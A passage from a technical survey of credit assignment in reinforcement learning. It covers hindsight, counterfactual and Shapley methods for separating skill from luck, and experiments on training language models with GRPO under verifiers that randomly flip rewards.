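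Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the state records only the step number. A new policy that always takes the first action produces a sequence that appears in about one in a million episodes of the data, so judging it by whole episodes would require a very large dataset. But each of its actions appears in half of the episodes. The coverage ratio C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data policy does. Here it is 2.

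Methods that see step rewards need only the small ratio. Jia and colleagues proved that it is also enough for totals. The agent fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, choosing from a finite set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in estimating any policy's return is at most on the order of

H^1.5 × √(C ln(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

where |𝓡| is the number of candidates and N the number of episodes. The agent can then insert the fitted rewards into the rest of the data and use any method designed for step rewards.

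This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. One reward may be too high in the morning and another too low in the afternoon, so that the total is right. A new policy might combine mornings and afternoons differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

The proof uses the Markov property, which makes the afternoon independent of the morning once the state at noon is known. If the morning's error varied among episodes that passed through the same noon state, the afternoon's error couldn't offset it, and the totals would often be wrong. Since the totals are nearly right, both errors must be almost constant given the noon state. The errors therefore cancel almost as well under a new policy that passes through familiar states.

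Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of step-by-step feedback probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the total rewards. Their theorem supports this only up to powers of H, the number of steps in an episode. The number of episodes the bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to H³, and H³ is a million when H is 100. The theorem also assumes that each action in each state has a fixed reward, so it excludes the reward noise that made whole-return credit 100 times less efficient above.

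A language model's final state contains the whole text, so covering every state means covering every sequence. In the coin-tossing example, this would raise C from 2 to about a million. Learning from totals may still be no worse than learning from step rewards in this setting, but the guarantee is too weak to be of much use for either.

### Turning outcomes into step rewards

An agent that can restart from an intermediate state can use final outcomes alone to estimate how good each step was. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any reference policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is optimal. The expected sum of these advantages under a new policy equals the new policy's return minus the reference policy's return, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount.

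Q-values lack this property. Suppose one action at the first step earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing immediately and 0.6 at the second step. With Q-values as step rewards, the first action scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the other scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because the late reward counts at both steps. If the reference policy takes the first action, the sums of advantages are 0 and −0.4, which rank the actions correctly. The paper proves that using Q-values can lose at least a third of the largest possible return.

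### When totals are exponentially worse

Chen and colleagues extended the theory from fixed datasets to an agent that gathers its own data through exploration. Their algorithm follows a promising policy for the first h steps of an episode and a fixed reference policy for the rest, and repeats this for every h. Holding the later policy fixed helps isolate the effect of the earlier actions.

The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum after a number of episodes on the order of

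C × d × H³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here C is the coverage ratio that the best possible dataset would have against all policies under consideration, and d measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. This is within a factor of about H of the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. The proof assumes that the candidates include the true rewards and optimal values, and that calculating values one step further back never leads outside the allowed functions. If actions have deterministic consequences, a simpler algorithm works without the latter assumption.

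However, if C is huge, seeing each step's reward can make an enormous difference. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which the agent guesses a hidden direction in d-dimensional space from a list of candidates. Its closeness to the hidden direction is 1 for a correct guess and at most 2/3 for any other. A correct guess also earns a bonus of 1/3. The average rewards are

first step: (1 + closeness + bonus) / 3
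second step: (1 − closeness) / 3
total: (2 + bonus) / 3

The second step's reward depends on how close the guess was, so the agent can use it to improve its guesses and find the answer in a number of episodes on the order of d²/ε². This dependence cancels out in the total reward, which averages 2/3 for every wrong guess and 7/9 for the correct one. An agent that sees only the total therefore has to test the candidates one by one. The number of candidates grows exponentially with d, and there can be more than 600 million in 100 dimensions.

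This is consistent with the upper bound. A dataset that covers every possible guess must divide its episodes among them, so C is at least the number of possible guesses. The step rewards were useful because they depended on closeness in a simple way, which let the agent learn about directions it had never tried.

### Passing credit back through traces

Temporal-difference learning offers a compromise between crediting the next step alone and crediting the whole return. Each state has an *eligibility trace*, e(s), which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. The agent then applies each temporal-difference error to all recently visited states at once:

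V(s) ← V(s) + α × e(s) × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is any state with a trace, and the states in the bracket are the ones the agent has just left and entered. At λ = 0, only the estimate for the state just left changes. At λ = 1, if the estimates stay fixed until the episode ends, the updates from an episode add up to crediting each state with the whole return that followed it.

Small values of λ introduce bias because the update relies on value estimates for later states, which may be wrong, while large values introduce variance because the update includes noise from many steps. The table shows both effects for the first state of a 100-step episode without discounting. The variance column assumes correct value estimates and noise with a variance of 1 at every step. The last column shows the share of a final-step reward that reaches the first state's update after one episode, assuming all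 estimates start at zero.

| λ | Variance | Share of final reward credited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 44 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

No value of λ suits both columns. A trace also fades at the same rate whether or not the action mattered, and the umbrella problem exposes this weakness.

### Redistributing the return

To find the steps that mattered, *RUDDER* (2018) trains a neural network that reads sequences to predict an episode's return, then divides the predicted return among the steps according to how much each contributed. One way is to credit each step with the change in the prediction.

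Suppose the two-action example continues for eight irrelevant steps before the agent learns the result. The prediction starts at 0.6, rises to 0.7 when the agent takes the better action, stays there through the irrelevant steps and jumps to 1 on success. The action gets a credit of +0.1, which is its advantage, and the irrelevant steps get zero. The last step gets the remaining +0.3, which is the kind of luck that hindsight methods try to separate from skill. After a failure, the action still gets +0.1 and the last step gets −0.7. Once the predictions are accurate, the action's credit no longer contains the noise of the outcome.

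In a test with adjustable delays, averaged over 100 trials, a Monte Carlo method that credits whole returns took about three times as long to learn as *RUDDER* at a delay of 10, and 19 times as long at a delay of 50. Q-learning took 19 times as long as RUDDER at a delay of 10 and 100 times as long at 35. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew. The Monte Carlo results varied greatly between trials, with a standard deviation close to the mean at the longest delay, but the differences between methods were far too large to be due to chance.

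*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later alternatives. One fits step rewards to the total by least squares, as Efroni and colleagues did, while another gives every step an equal share, like the rule Minsky considered. A third fits the total using a random selection of steps, which takes less computation but gives less accurate estimates. All of them learn from the same totals, so none can separate the effects of actions that always occur together. If the plant always gets water and fertilizer on the same days, a network may credit 3 centimetres to one and 2 to the other, but any split that adds up to 5 would fit the data equally well.

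## Experiments in simulated tasks that separate luck from skill

People often find out afterwards how lucky they were. A farmer who plants a new seed in April doesn't know how much rain will fall, but by September he does. If he compares his harvest with the usual harvest in years with similar rainfall, he needs far fewer years to find out whether the seed is better. A reinforcement learning agent can make the same adjustment if it can work out which later events were luck.

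### What an agent may subtract in hindsight

REINFORCE multiplies ∇ log π(a|s) by G − b, where G is the return and b is a baseline. A baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the average update. The baseline can also depend on later events, as long as it is independent of the action given the state. For a given state, the average of b × ∇ log π(a|s) is then the product of the two factors' averages, which is zero because ∇ log π(a|s) averages to zero.

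Suppose the better of two actions adds 1 to the reward and the worse one adds nothing, and chance then adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. For the agent that picks each action half the time, with a baseline of 0.5, each update toward the better action is either +5.25 or −4.75, ignoring step size. The updates average +0.25, but half of them go in the wrong direction. If the agent sees afterwards what chance added and subtracts that as well, every update is exactly +0.25. This removes a variance of 100 from the reward and leaves only the action's effect. By the normal approximation, an agent that compares raw averages needs about 540 tries of each action to be 95% confident which is better, but it needs only one try of each after the subtraction.

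The subtraction distorts the agent's estimate of an action's effect if the action caused part of what the agent subtracts. For example, a student who wants to know whether revision helps might adjust her marks for the difficulty of each exam. If she measures difficulty by how hard the exam felt to her, the adjustment will remove some of the benefit she is trying to measure, because revision makes an exam feel easier. The class average avoids this problem if her revision has no effect on it.

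In the example with the chance term, suppose the subtracted quantity is on average k higher after the better action than after the worse one. The gap between the actions shrinks from 1 to 1 − k. At k = 0.5, half of the better action's advantage remains, and at k = 1 none does. At k = 2 the gap is −1, so the agent learns to take the worse action, and more data only reinforces this error.

When the gap disappears, the agent treats every outcome as chance, which Mesnard, Weber and colleagues compare to learned helplessness in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They also derive a correction that lets the agent use almost any later information Φ. It multiplies the baseline by π(a|s)/P(a|s,Φ), where P(a|s,Φ) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given Φ. This removes the bias, but the ratio varies between episodes and can add more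 variance than the better baseline removes.

A baseline cannot remove the effect of luck that the agent cannot observe. In the two-action example with success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the agent sees only a reward of one or zero after each try, so it has no estimate of luck to subtract.

### Weighting rewards by what they reveal

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2019) started this line of work with a method that reweights rewards instead of subtracting luck. The agent trains a *hindsight model*, h(a|s,u), which estimates the probability that it took action a in state s given that outcome u followed. The outcome can be a later state or the return. A later reward then counts toward action a with the weight

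h(a|s,u) / π(a|s)

The weight is above 1 if the outcome makes the action more likely in retrospect, and 1 if the outcome carries no information about the action. The agent updates every action this way, including those it did not take.

For the half-and-half agent in the two-action example, 60% of tries succeed, and 58.3% of the successes come from the better action. After a success, the better action gets a credit of 0.583/0.5 = 1.17 and the worse one gets 0.83, whichever action the agent took. After a failure, both get zero. Averaged over all tries, the credits are 0.6 × 1.17 = 0.7 and 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5, which are the true success rates. No update favours the worse action, and the variance of an update is 0.0017, compared with 0.0575 for REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.6.

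However, this calculation assumes that the agent already knows the 58.3% figure, and therefore which action is better. Learning that figure takes about as many tries as comparing the actions directly, so in a one-step choice the method only moves the noise from the policy updates to the hindsight model.

In longer tasks, the model can reduce noise by learning that the rewards at some steps carry no information about an earlier action. It gives those rewards a weight of 1 for every possible action. Equal credit for all actions cancels out in the update, so those rewards add no noise to it.

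### Learning what to subtract

Mesnard and colleagues explain their method with a football match. Alice joins a game with strangers and plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected an even match, her baseline is 0. The win then reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes.

Suppose teams with Megan win 90% of such matches. The expected reward given Megan's ability is then 0.8, and subtracting it reduces the credit for the win from 1 to 0.2. Alice's play does not affect Megan's ability, so this subtraction adds no bias. Subtracting the number of goals Alice's team scored would add bias, because her play affects that number.

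Designers sometimes know what to subtract. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, developers gave the baseline access to the opponent's private observations. *Counterfactual credit assignment* learns it from experience instead. A hindsight network reads the whole episode and compresses it into a summary Φ, and the update becomes

θ ← θ + α (G − V(s,Φ)) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here V(s,Φ) is the average return from state s given the summary Φ. The hindsight network is trained to make V(s,Φ) accurate, which requires the summary to contain the events that affected the return. The network is also penalized if the summary helps a separate predictor identify the agent's action from s and Φ. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the predictor's, and it is zero only if the summary does not improve the predictor's predictions.

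If the summary is exactly independent of the action, the average update is correct and the average squared advantage estimate is no larger than with the ordinary baseline V(s). A trained network's summary is only approximately independent, and Mesnard and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their first task, the agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to choose the same number. The reward was minus the squared distance between the two numbers, plus noise. The agent also received a feedback signal that mixed its action with the noise.

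As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient's performance fell sharply, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, though, the new method's performance dropped, because the summary still contained some information about the action and the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance. A weaker penalty made this problem much worse. Each result is an average of six runs.

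Their larger test was Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, for no reward, and collect ten apples in the second. In the third room, it earns 1 for opening a door, but only if it has the key. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 each or all worth 10 each, so an agent that collects all ten earns 10 or 100. If the two are equally likely, the standard deviation of the apple reward is 45 times the reward for the door. Taking the key does not affect what the apples are worth, so the agent can subtract their value in hindsight.

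An ordinary actor-critic agent, which uses a learned V(s) as its baseline, needed around three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment solved the task quickly and consistently, and outperformed two versions of the 2019 hindsight method. When every apple was worth 1, both the actor-critic agent and counterfactual credit assignment solved the task perfectly. The 2019 method performed poorly on both the door and the apples, probably because its updates depend directly on hindsight probabilities that the model may have learned badly.

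### From later states to later rewards

Meulemans and colleagues (2023) found a more basic problem with the 2019 method in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?*. A later state may reveal which action the agent took, for example because the agent is now carrying a key. The hindsight model then assigns that action a probability of 1, so the weight is 1/π(a|s) for that action and 0 for all others. With these weights, the update is identical to REINFORCE and just as noisy.

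COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis) bases its hindsight model on later rewards instead of later states. In a key-to-door task, a reward for opening the door is strong evidence that the agent took the key. A reward for an apple is no evidence either way, so the apples don't affect the credit for taking the key.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that COCOA still has a weakness because it applies hindsight weights only to rewards from later steps and credits the reward at the action's own step as REINFORCE does. The key-to-door task that Meulemans and colleagues used hardly exposes this weakness, because the step where the agent picks up the key has no noisy reward.

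To expose it, Ramesh and colleagues used a 50-step version of the umbrella problem in which only the first action matters. The final reward is +0.02 if that action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. Every earlier step gives −0.08 or +0.12 at random. The noise in the whole return has a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 17 times the difference that the first action makes. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than their variant, R-HCA, which also applies the weights to the immediate reward:

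Q(s,a) = E[ Σ γᵏ × h(a|s,rₖ)/π(a|s) × rₖ ], summed from k = 0

Here rₖ is the reward k steps after the action. COCOA's weighted sum starts at k = 1.

The difference is easiest to see in one of their tests, a one-step choice between two actions with average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. For an agent that chose each action half the time, the variance of an update was 5.99 with COCOA and 0.11 with R-HCA. A reward of 5 raises the probability that the agent took the better action only from 50% to 55%, so R-HCA gives both actions almost the same credit, while COCOA gives all of it to the action the agent took. As in the two-action example above, this comparison assumes exact hindsight probabilities.

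R-HCA also learned fastest in the umbrella task when it had to train its own hindsight model. A version of COCOA that used later states did no better than actor-critic agents, which makes sense because the state in this task records the first action.

Another test varied the noise and the delay separately. A fruit falls down a grid for 39 steps, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it, but the paddle freezes after the first L steps. The agent receives a reward of +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, and every earlier step randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward.

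| Noise per step | Paddle freezes after 4 steps | Paddle moves to the end |
|---|---|---|
| ±1.5 | R-HCA performs well, actor-critic fails almost entirely | Actor-critic is competitive with R-HCA |
| ±0.5 | R-HCA loses its advantage | Actor-critic is ahead |

Hindsight therefore helped most when the noise was strong and the important actions came long before their result. At the lower noise level, actor-critic did best for nearly every value of L. It also did far better than all the hindsight methods in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which the reward depends on speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the hindsight model could not identify which action had produced a reward with so many causes. The model also has to keep relearning, because the probability that a given action led to an outcome changes with the policy.

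### Splitting a return into skill and luck

The methods above try to keep luck out of the updates without measuring it. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, gave luck an exact definition. They treat chance as a second player, "nature", who picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. Nature's move is lucky if it leads to a state that is worth more than the average next state:

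luck = V(s′) − average of V(s′) over all possible next states

The return of any episode is then an exact sum:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ × (advantage of the action at step t + γ × luck of the move that followed)

Suppose an agent first picks one of two actions, which lead to a treasure room with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. In the room, it either opens a chest for a reward of 1 or walks past it for nothing. Outside the room there is nothing to earn. The agent makes each choice by coin toss, so being in the room is worth 0.5 and the start is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. There is no discounting. If the agent picks the better action, reaches the room and opens the chest, its return of 1 divides as follows:

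| Part of the return | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average return from the start | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Skill in picking the better action | 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Luck in reaching the room | 0.50 − 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Skill in opening the chest | 1 − 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | | 1.00 |

To estimate these parts, the agent fits them to observed returns by least squares. The skill terms must average zero over the policy's choices in each state, which is easy to enforce because the agent knows its own policy. The luck terms must average zero over the possible next states, so the agent has to train a model of the environment to estimate the probabilities of those states. This extra step lets the agent learn from episodes that a different policy produced, because the sum holds for any episode.

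Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 runs per setting. Leaving out the luck terms made no difference in the games without chance, as the theory predicts, but lowered scores in the games with chance. Scores in those games fell further when the agent also ignored the skill terms of later actions.

The formula assumes a fixed reward for each action in each state, so luck can come only from the next state. A verifier's random mistakes would count as luck only if the designer treated each verdict as part of the next state.

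### Replaying an episode with different actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tests directly whether actions mattered by changing them in a simulator. After an episode, the simulator replays it with some of the actions replaced by new draws from a comparison policy, which during training is the agent's current policy. As long as the replay is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action, the simulator reuses the recorded next state and reward, including the noise. When the state or action differs, it draws a new next state and reward.

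For any set Z of actions, the contribution to the return is

f(Z) = original return − return of a replay that replaces the actions in Z

The effect of replacing one action can depend on which others the replay replaces. For example, picking up a key is useless if nobody opens the door. To divide the credit, Li and colleagues use the *Shapley value* from game theory, which credits each action with the amount it adds to f when the actions are replaced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

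Suppose a two-step task gives a reward of 1 only if both actions are right, and an agent that picks the right action half the time at each step gets both right on one attempt. Replacing either action lowers the expected return to 0.5, and replacing both lowers it to 0.25. The first action replaced adds 0.5 to f, and the second adds 0.25. Each action is replaced first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.375.

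The two credits add up to 0.75, the return of 1 minus the 0.25 that a complete replay earns on average. Credits always add up to this difference. A complete replay replaces every action, so it carries no information about the original choices. By the same principle as before, subtracting its return leaves the average update the same as with REINFORCE.

A set of 100 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so the method picks subsets at random and uses each replay to update the credit of every action. In the noisy tasks, it uses only one replay per episode. Li and colleagues combined these credits with PPO.

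### A skill branch and a luck branch

Their main test of luck has 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, one final action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start determines whether the reward is about 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. No other action affects the reward, and noise can be added to every reward.

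The best policy, choosing the skill branch and then the right final action, earns twice as much on average as the luck branch. An untrained agent that picks each final action with equal probability earns the same average reward on both branches. Choosing the skill branch therefore has no advantage until the agent has started to learn the right final action, which it takes 98 steps after choosing the branch.

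On average, the Shapley formula separates skill from luck well. Ignoring discounting and noise, when an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability succeeds on the skill branch, the formula gives its last action a credit of 0.375 and its first action 0.125. On the luck branch, both credits average zero over the two results of the coin toss. The first action still gets some credit in a single lucky episode, but unlucky episodes cancel it. Among the methods the paper compares, only the Shapley method gave the first action more credit for skill than for luck. Only the Shapley method and the ordinary advantage gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit.

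Li and colleagues expected the 2019 hindsight method to fail because both branches end in the same observation, so that observation gives no information about the first action. They also expected methods that cannot pass credit back over 100 steps to settle on the luck branch.

The comparison included REINFORCE, PPO and eight earlier credit methods, among them RUDDER, COCOA and counterfactual credit assignment. Each condition had 50 runs. A run succeeded if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the right action with a probability above 0.9 at every step where the choice mattered.

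| Noise in each reward | Shapley method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slightly below the best | Several match or beat it, and the 2019 hindsight method fails |
| Standard deviation 3 | Highest success rate and fastest learning | All do worse than without noise, and REINFORCE and PPO fail |

Without noise, the Shapley method's random choice of replays slightly lowers its performance. When the reward noise has a standard deviation of 3, the noise in a whole return has a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the discounted returns of the two branches differ by less than 0.5 even when the agent plays the skill branch perfectly. By the normal approximation, an agent that compares whole returns would need about 20,000 episodes on each branch to tell them apart, but the runs stopped after 3,000.

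The failures of REINFORCE and PPO fit the prediction about the luck branch but do not confirm it. A run also fails if the agent chooses the skill branch and then takes the wrong final action, so the success rates don't show how often an agent settled on the luck branch.

In a simpler task, only the first of 100 actions matters, and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the Shapley method succeeded every time, REINFORCE about 58% of the time and PPO about 5%. REINFORCE did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues describe its policy as drifting at random, which leads to the right one of two actions about half the time.

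### Where the noise cancels

Li and colleagues attribute these gains to shared noise. In their simplest example, a coin toss adds 100 or 0 to the reward, and the action adds 1 or 0. If the original and the replay use the same toss but different actions, their rewards differ by exactly 1, even though the variance of the reward is 2,500.

This requires the simulator to use the same random numbers for both actions. The paper's simulation rule reuses them only while the replay matches the recorded state and action. Once a replay switches to the other branch, the simulator draws new noise for every later step, so the comparison between branches includes noise from two episodes. Cancellation therefore explains the accurate credit for the last action better than the accurate credit for the first. The paper does not include an experiment without shared random numbers, which would show how much sharing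 them contributes.

Replaying each episode once doubles the number of simulated steps per episode, but in the noisy tasks the method still used fewer steps overall because it needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In another test, the agent had to take up to 25 correct actions in a row while each step offered a smaller immediate reward for stopping. Only the Shapley method still worked beyond ten steps, provided that it also replayed its most informative episodes more often. But it used 16 replays per episode there and had no advantage in total simulated steps.

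The credits also depend on the comparison policy. In a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, all 13 steps received almost equal credit when the comparison policy acted at random. When the comparison policy already encoded the route but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit. Both results are valid because an action's contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise.

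### How far the results carry

In these tasks, the designers chose which actions matter and added noise that is independent of those actions. Researchers can therefore check whether a method assigns credit correctly, but the design also favours methods that assume this independence. When nobody knows in advance which events the agent caused, a hindsight network has to learn this from data, and in the matching-number task even small errors in what it learned harmed learning.

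Each method also has a requirement that may be hard to meet in a larger task. The hindsight methods need accurate probabilities for past actions, which were already hard to get in Lunar Lander. Pan and Schölkopf's method needs a model of the environment. The Shapley method needs a simulator that can restart from a recorded state, which rules out most learning in the physical world. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

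In all these experiments, the observed reward was the one the agent was supposed to maximize. Separating luck from skill does not help against systematic reward errors. If a verifier gives longer answers higher scores, a replay with a shorter answer scores lower, and the method correctly attributes the reward to length. Better credit assignment would then make the agent learn to write long answers faster.

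## Language-model training with randomly flipped rewards

When a verifier gives one verdict on a whole answer, the language model's task is close to a one-step choice, and random errors multiply the gap in expected reward between good and bad answers by J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. Because training ends after a fixed budget, an error that only slows learning can still lower the final score.

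### How random errors change the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast GRPO removes bad answers to a single question. Let p be the probability of a bad answer, and let training adjust its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). After a bad rollout with advantage A, the update changes z by ηA(1 − p), where η is the step size. After a good rollout it changes z by −ηAp. Since a share p of rollouts is bad and a share 1 − p is good, the average change in z is

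η p(1 − p) (A_bad − A_good)

where A_bad and A_good are the average advantages of bad and good answers. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so this factor appears a second time:

dp/dt = −η p²(1 − p)² (A_good − A_bad)

The verifier's errors affect only the last bracket. The average observed rewards of good and bad answers differ by J, and GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation σ of the observed rewards, which gives

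dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q = 1 − ρ− − Jp is the share of all rollouts that earn a reward.

Suppose half of the answers are bad (p = 0.5) and ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2. Then J is 0.6 and q is 0.5, so σ is 0.5, the same as with a perfect verifier, and learning runs at 60% of the clean speed. This percentage falls as p moves away from 0.5. At p = 0.1, it is only 41%, because σ is 0.44 with the errors and 0.30 without them. The table shows the training time needed to get from p = 0.5 to lower values, in units of 1/η.

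| Bad answers reduced to | Perfect verifier | ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 75 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 680 | 11 |

The ratio grows because of the false negatives. When nearly every answer is good, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical rewards, so σ is tiny and GRPO magnifies the penalty for a rare bad answer. If the verifier rejects a fifth of the good answers, σ never falls below 0.4, and GRPO magnifies that penalty far less. In the long run, p shrinks like 1/t with false negatives and like 1/t² without them. Rad and colleagues estimate that noise slows training by a factor of 1/J, so training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. This estimate is reasonable near p = 0.5 when the two error rates are equal, but it underestimates the slowdown late in training.

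### Three regimes, and what the derivation assumes

Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and with enough training the noisy run reaches the same result as the clean one. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, though chance differences between rollouts in a small group still change it. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model loses its earlier ability.

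The derivation assumes that the model sometimes produces good answers. If p is exactly 1, training has nothing to reinforce and cannot help. Even at p = 0.99, training with a perfect verifier reduces p about 127 times more slowly than at p = 0.5, and error rates of 0.2 make training nearly seven times slower still.

It also assumes random errors, small steps, groups large enough for averages to be accurate, and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It treats each question separately, although in a real model all questions share the same weights. Rad and colleagues extended it to questions with several kinds of good and bad answers. This multiplies the speed by another positive factor, so J still determines the direction. Among the good kinds, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

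### A test on programming problems

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each solution against the problem's unit tests and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Each group had eight rollouts. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| ρ+ | ρ− | J | Problems solved | Change from the untrained model |
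|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

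The collapse at J = −0.1 is faster than the formula predicts, since runs with a J of 0.3 changed much less in the same time. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a model that is getting worse writes longer answers. The training software gave a reward of zero to answers it cut off for length, so longer answers would add false negatives and lower J further.

At the same J of 0.3, false positives lower the score more than false negatives do. The difference is 1.4 points, or about eight of 594 problems. Rad and colleagues link it to the long-run rates above, but those rates imply the opposite order, because p shrinks faster in the run without false negatives.

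The formula does predict the right order for the start of training, when about 87% of answers are bad. With false negatives only, 4% of rollouts earn a reward, and all of them are good. With false positives only, 74% earn a reward, but just 17% of those are good. The values of σ are 0.19 and 0.44, so with very large groups the false-negative run should start out 2.3 times as fast. With groups of eight rollouts, it should start only about 25% faster, because 73% of its groups contain no rewards and so provide no training signal. These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that all problems are equally hard.

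### Flipping whole groups or single rollouts

Two verifiers with the same error rates can have very different effects on training if one makes its mistakes independently and the other makes them together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four arrangements on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward for a solution was the share of tests it passed. The errors flipped one of the following:

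- a single test result of a single solution
- all the test results of one solution
- the results of one test for all 16 solutions
- every result in the group

Flipping a whole group has a simple effect. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens at a flip rate f, then

expected advantage = (1 − f) × clean advantage − f × clean advantage = (1 − 2f) × clean advantage

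Both error rates equal the flip rate f, so J = 1 − 2f. In the earlier group of eight with two correct rollouts, a flip rate of 20% reduces the average advantage of a correct rollout from +1.73 to +1.04. The proportional reduction is the same however many answers are correct.

Flipping rewards independently within a group does more damage than flipping the whole group's rewards together. If only one of eight rollouts is correct, independent flips at a 20% rate cut its average advantage to 48% of the clean value, compared with 60% for whole-group flips. If all eight are wrong, a whole-group flip gives them the same reward, so the advantages stay at zero. Independent flips reward at least one of them 83% of the time, and the model then learns to prefer some answers over others that are equally bad.

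The training results mostly fit this account. These are the rewards on 90 validation problems at the end of training with a flip rate of 10%, scored without errors:

| What the errors flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all solutions | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one solution | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

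Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little. But for both models, the two arrangements that treat all solutions alike did better than the two that don't.

Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips with Qwen3 8B in more detail, using three to six runs at each flip rate. They averaged two fixed evaluations near the end of each run to avoid picking a score that was high by chance.

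| Flip rate | J | Late reward | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss was below one point at every tested rate up to 20%, but the interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. The intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. The evidence for the title's claim that an imperfect verifier is "good enough" comes mainly from one model and the least harmful kind of error. The errors were redrawn each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong verdict.

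At a flip rate of 50%, where J is zero, the late reward varied widely among the four runs and fell to an average of 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487. Before falling, these runs had reached peaks averaging 0.599. The model could still learn to format its answers, because the flips did not affect the 0.25 penalty for solutions without a proper code block.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, they decided once whether to turn all passes into failures, and once whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happens, all the rewards become equal and the group provides no training signal about correctness. If both happen, the advantages change sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the results neither support nor contradict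 the finding that false positives do more harm.

### Why other experiments lost more

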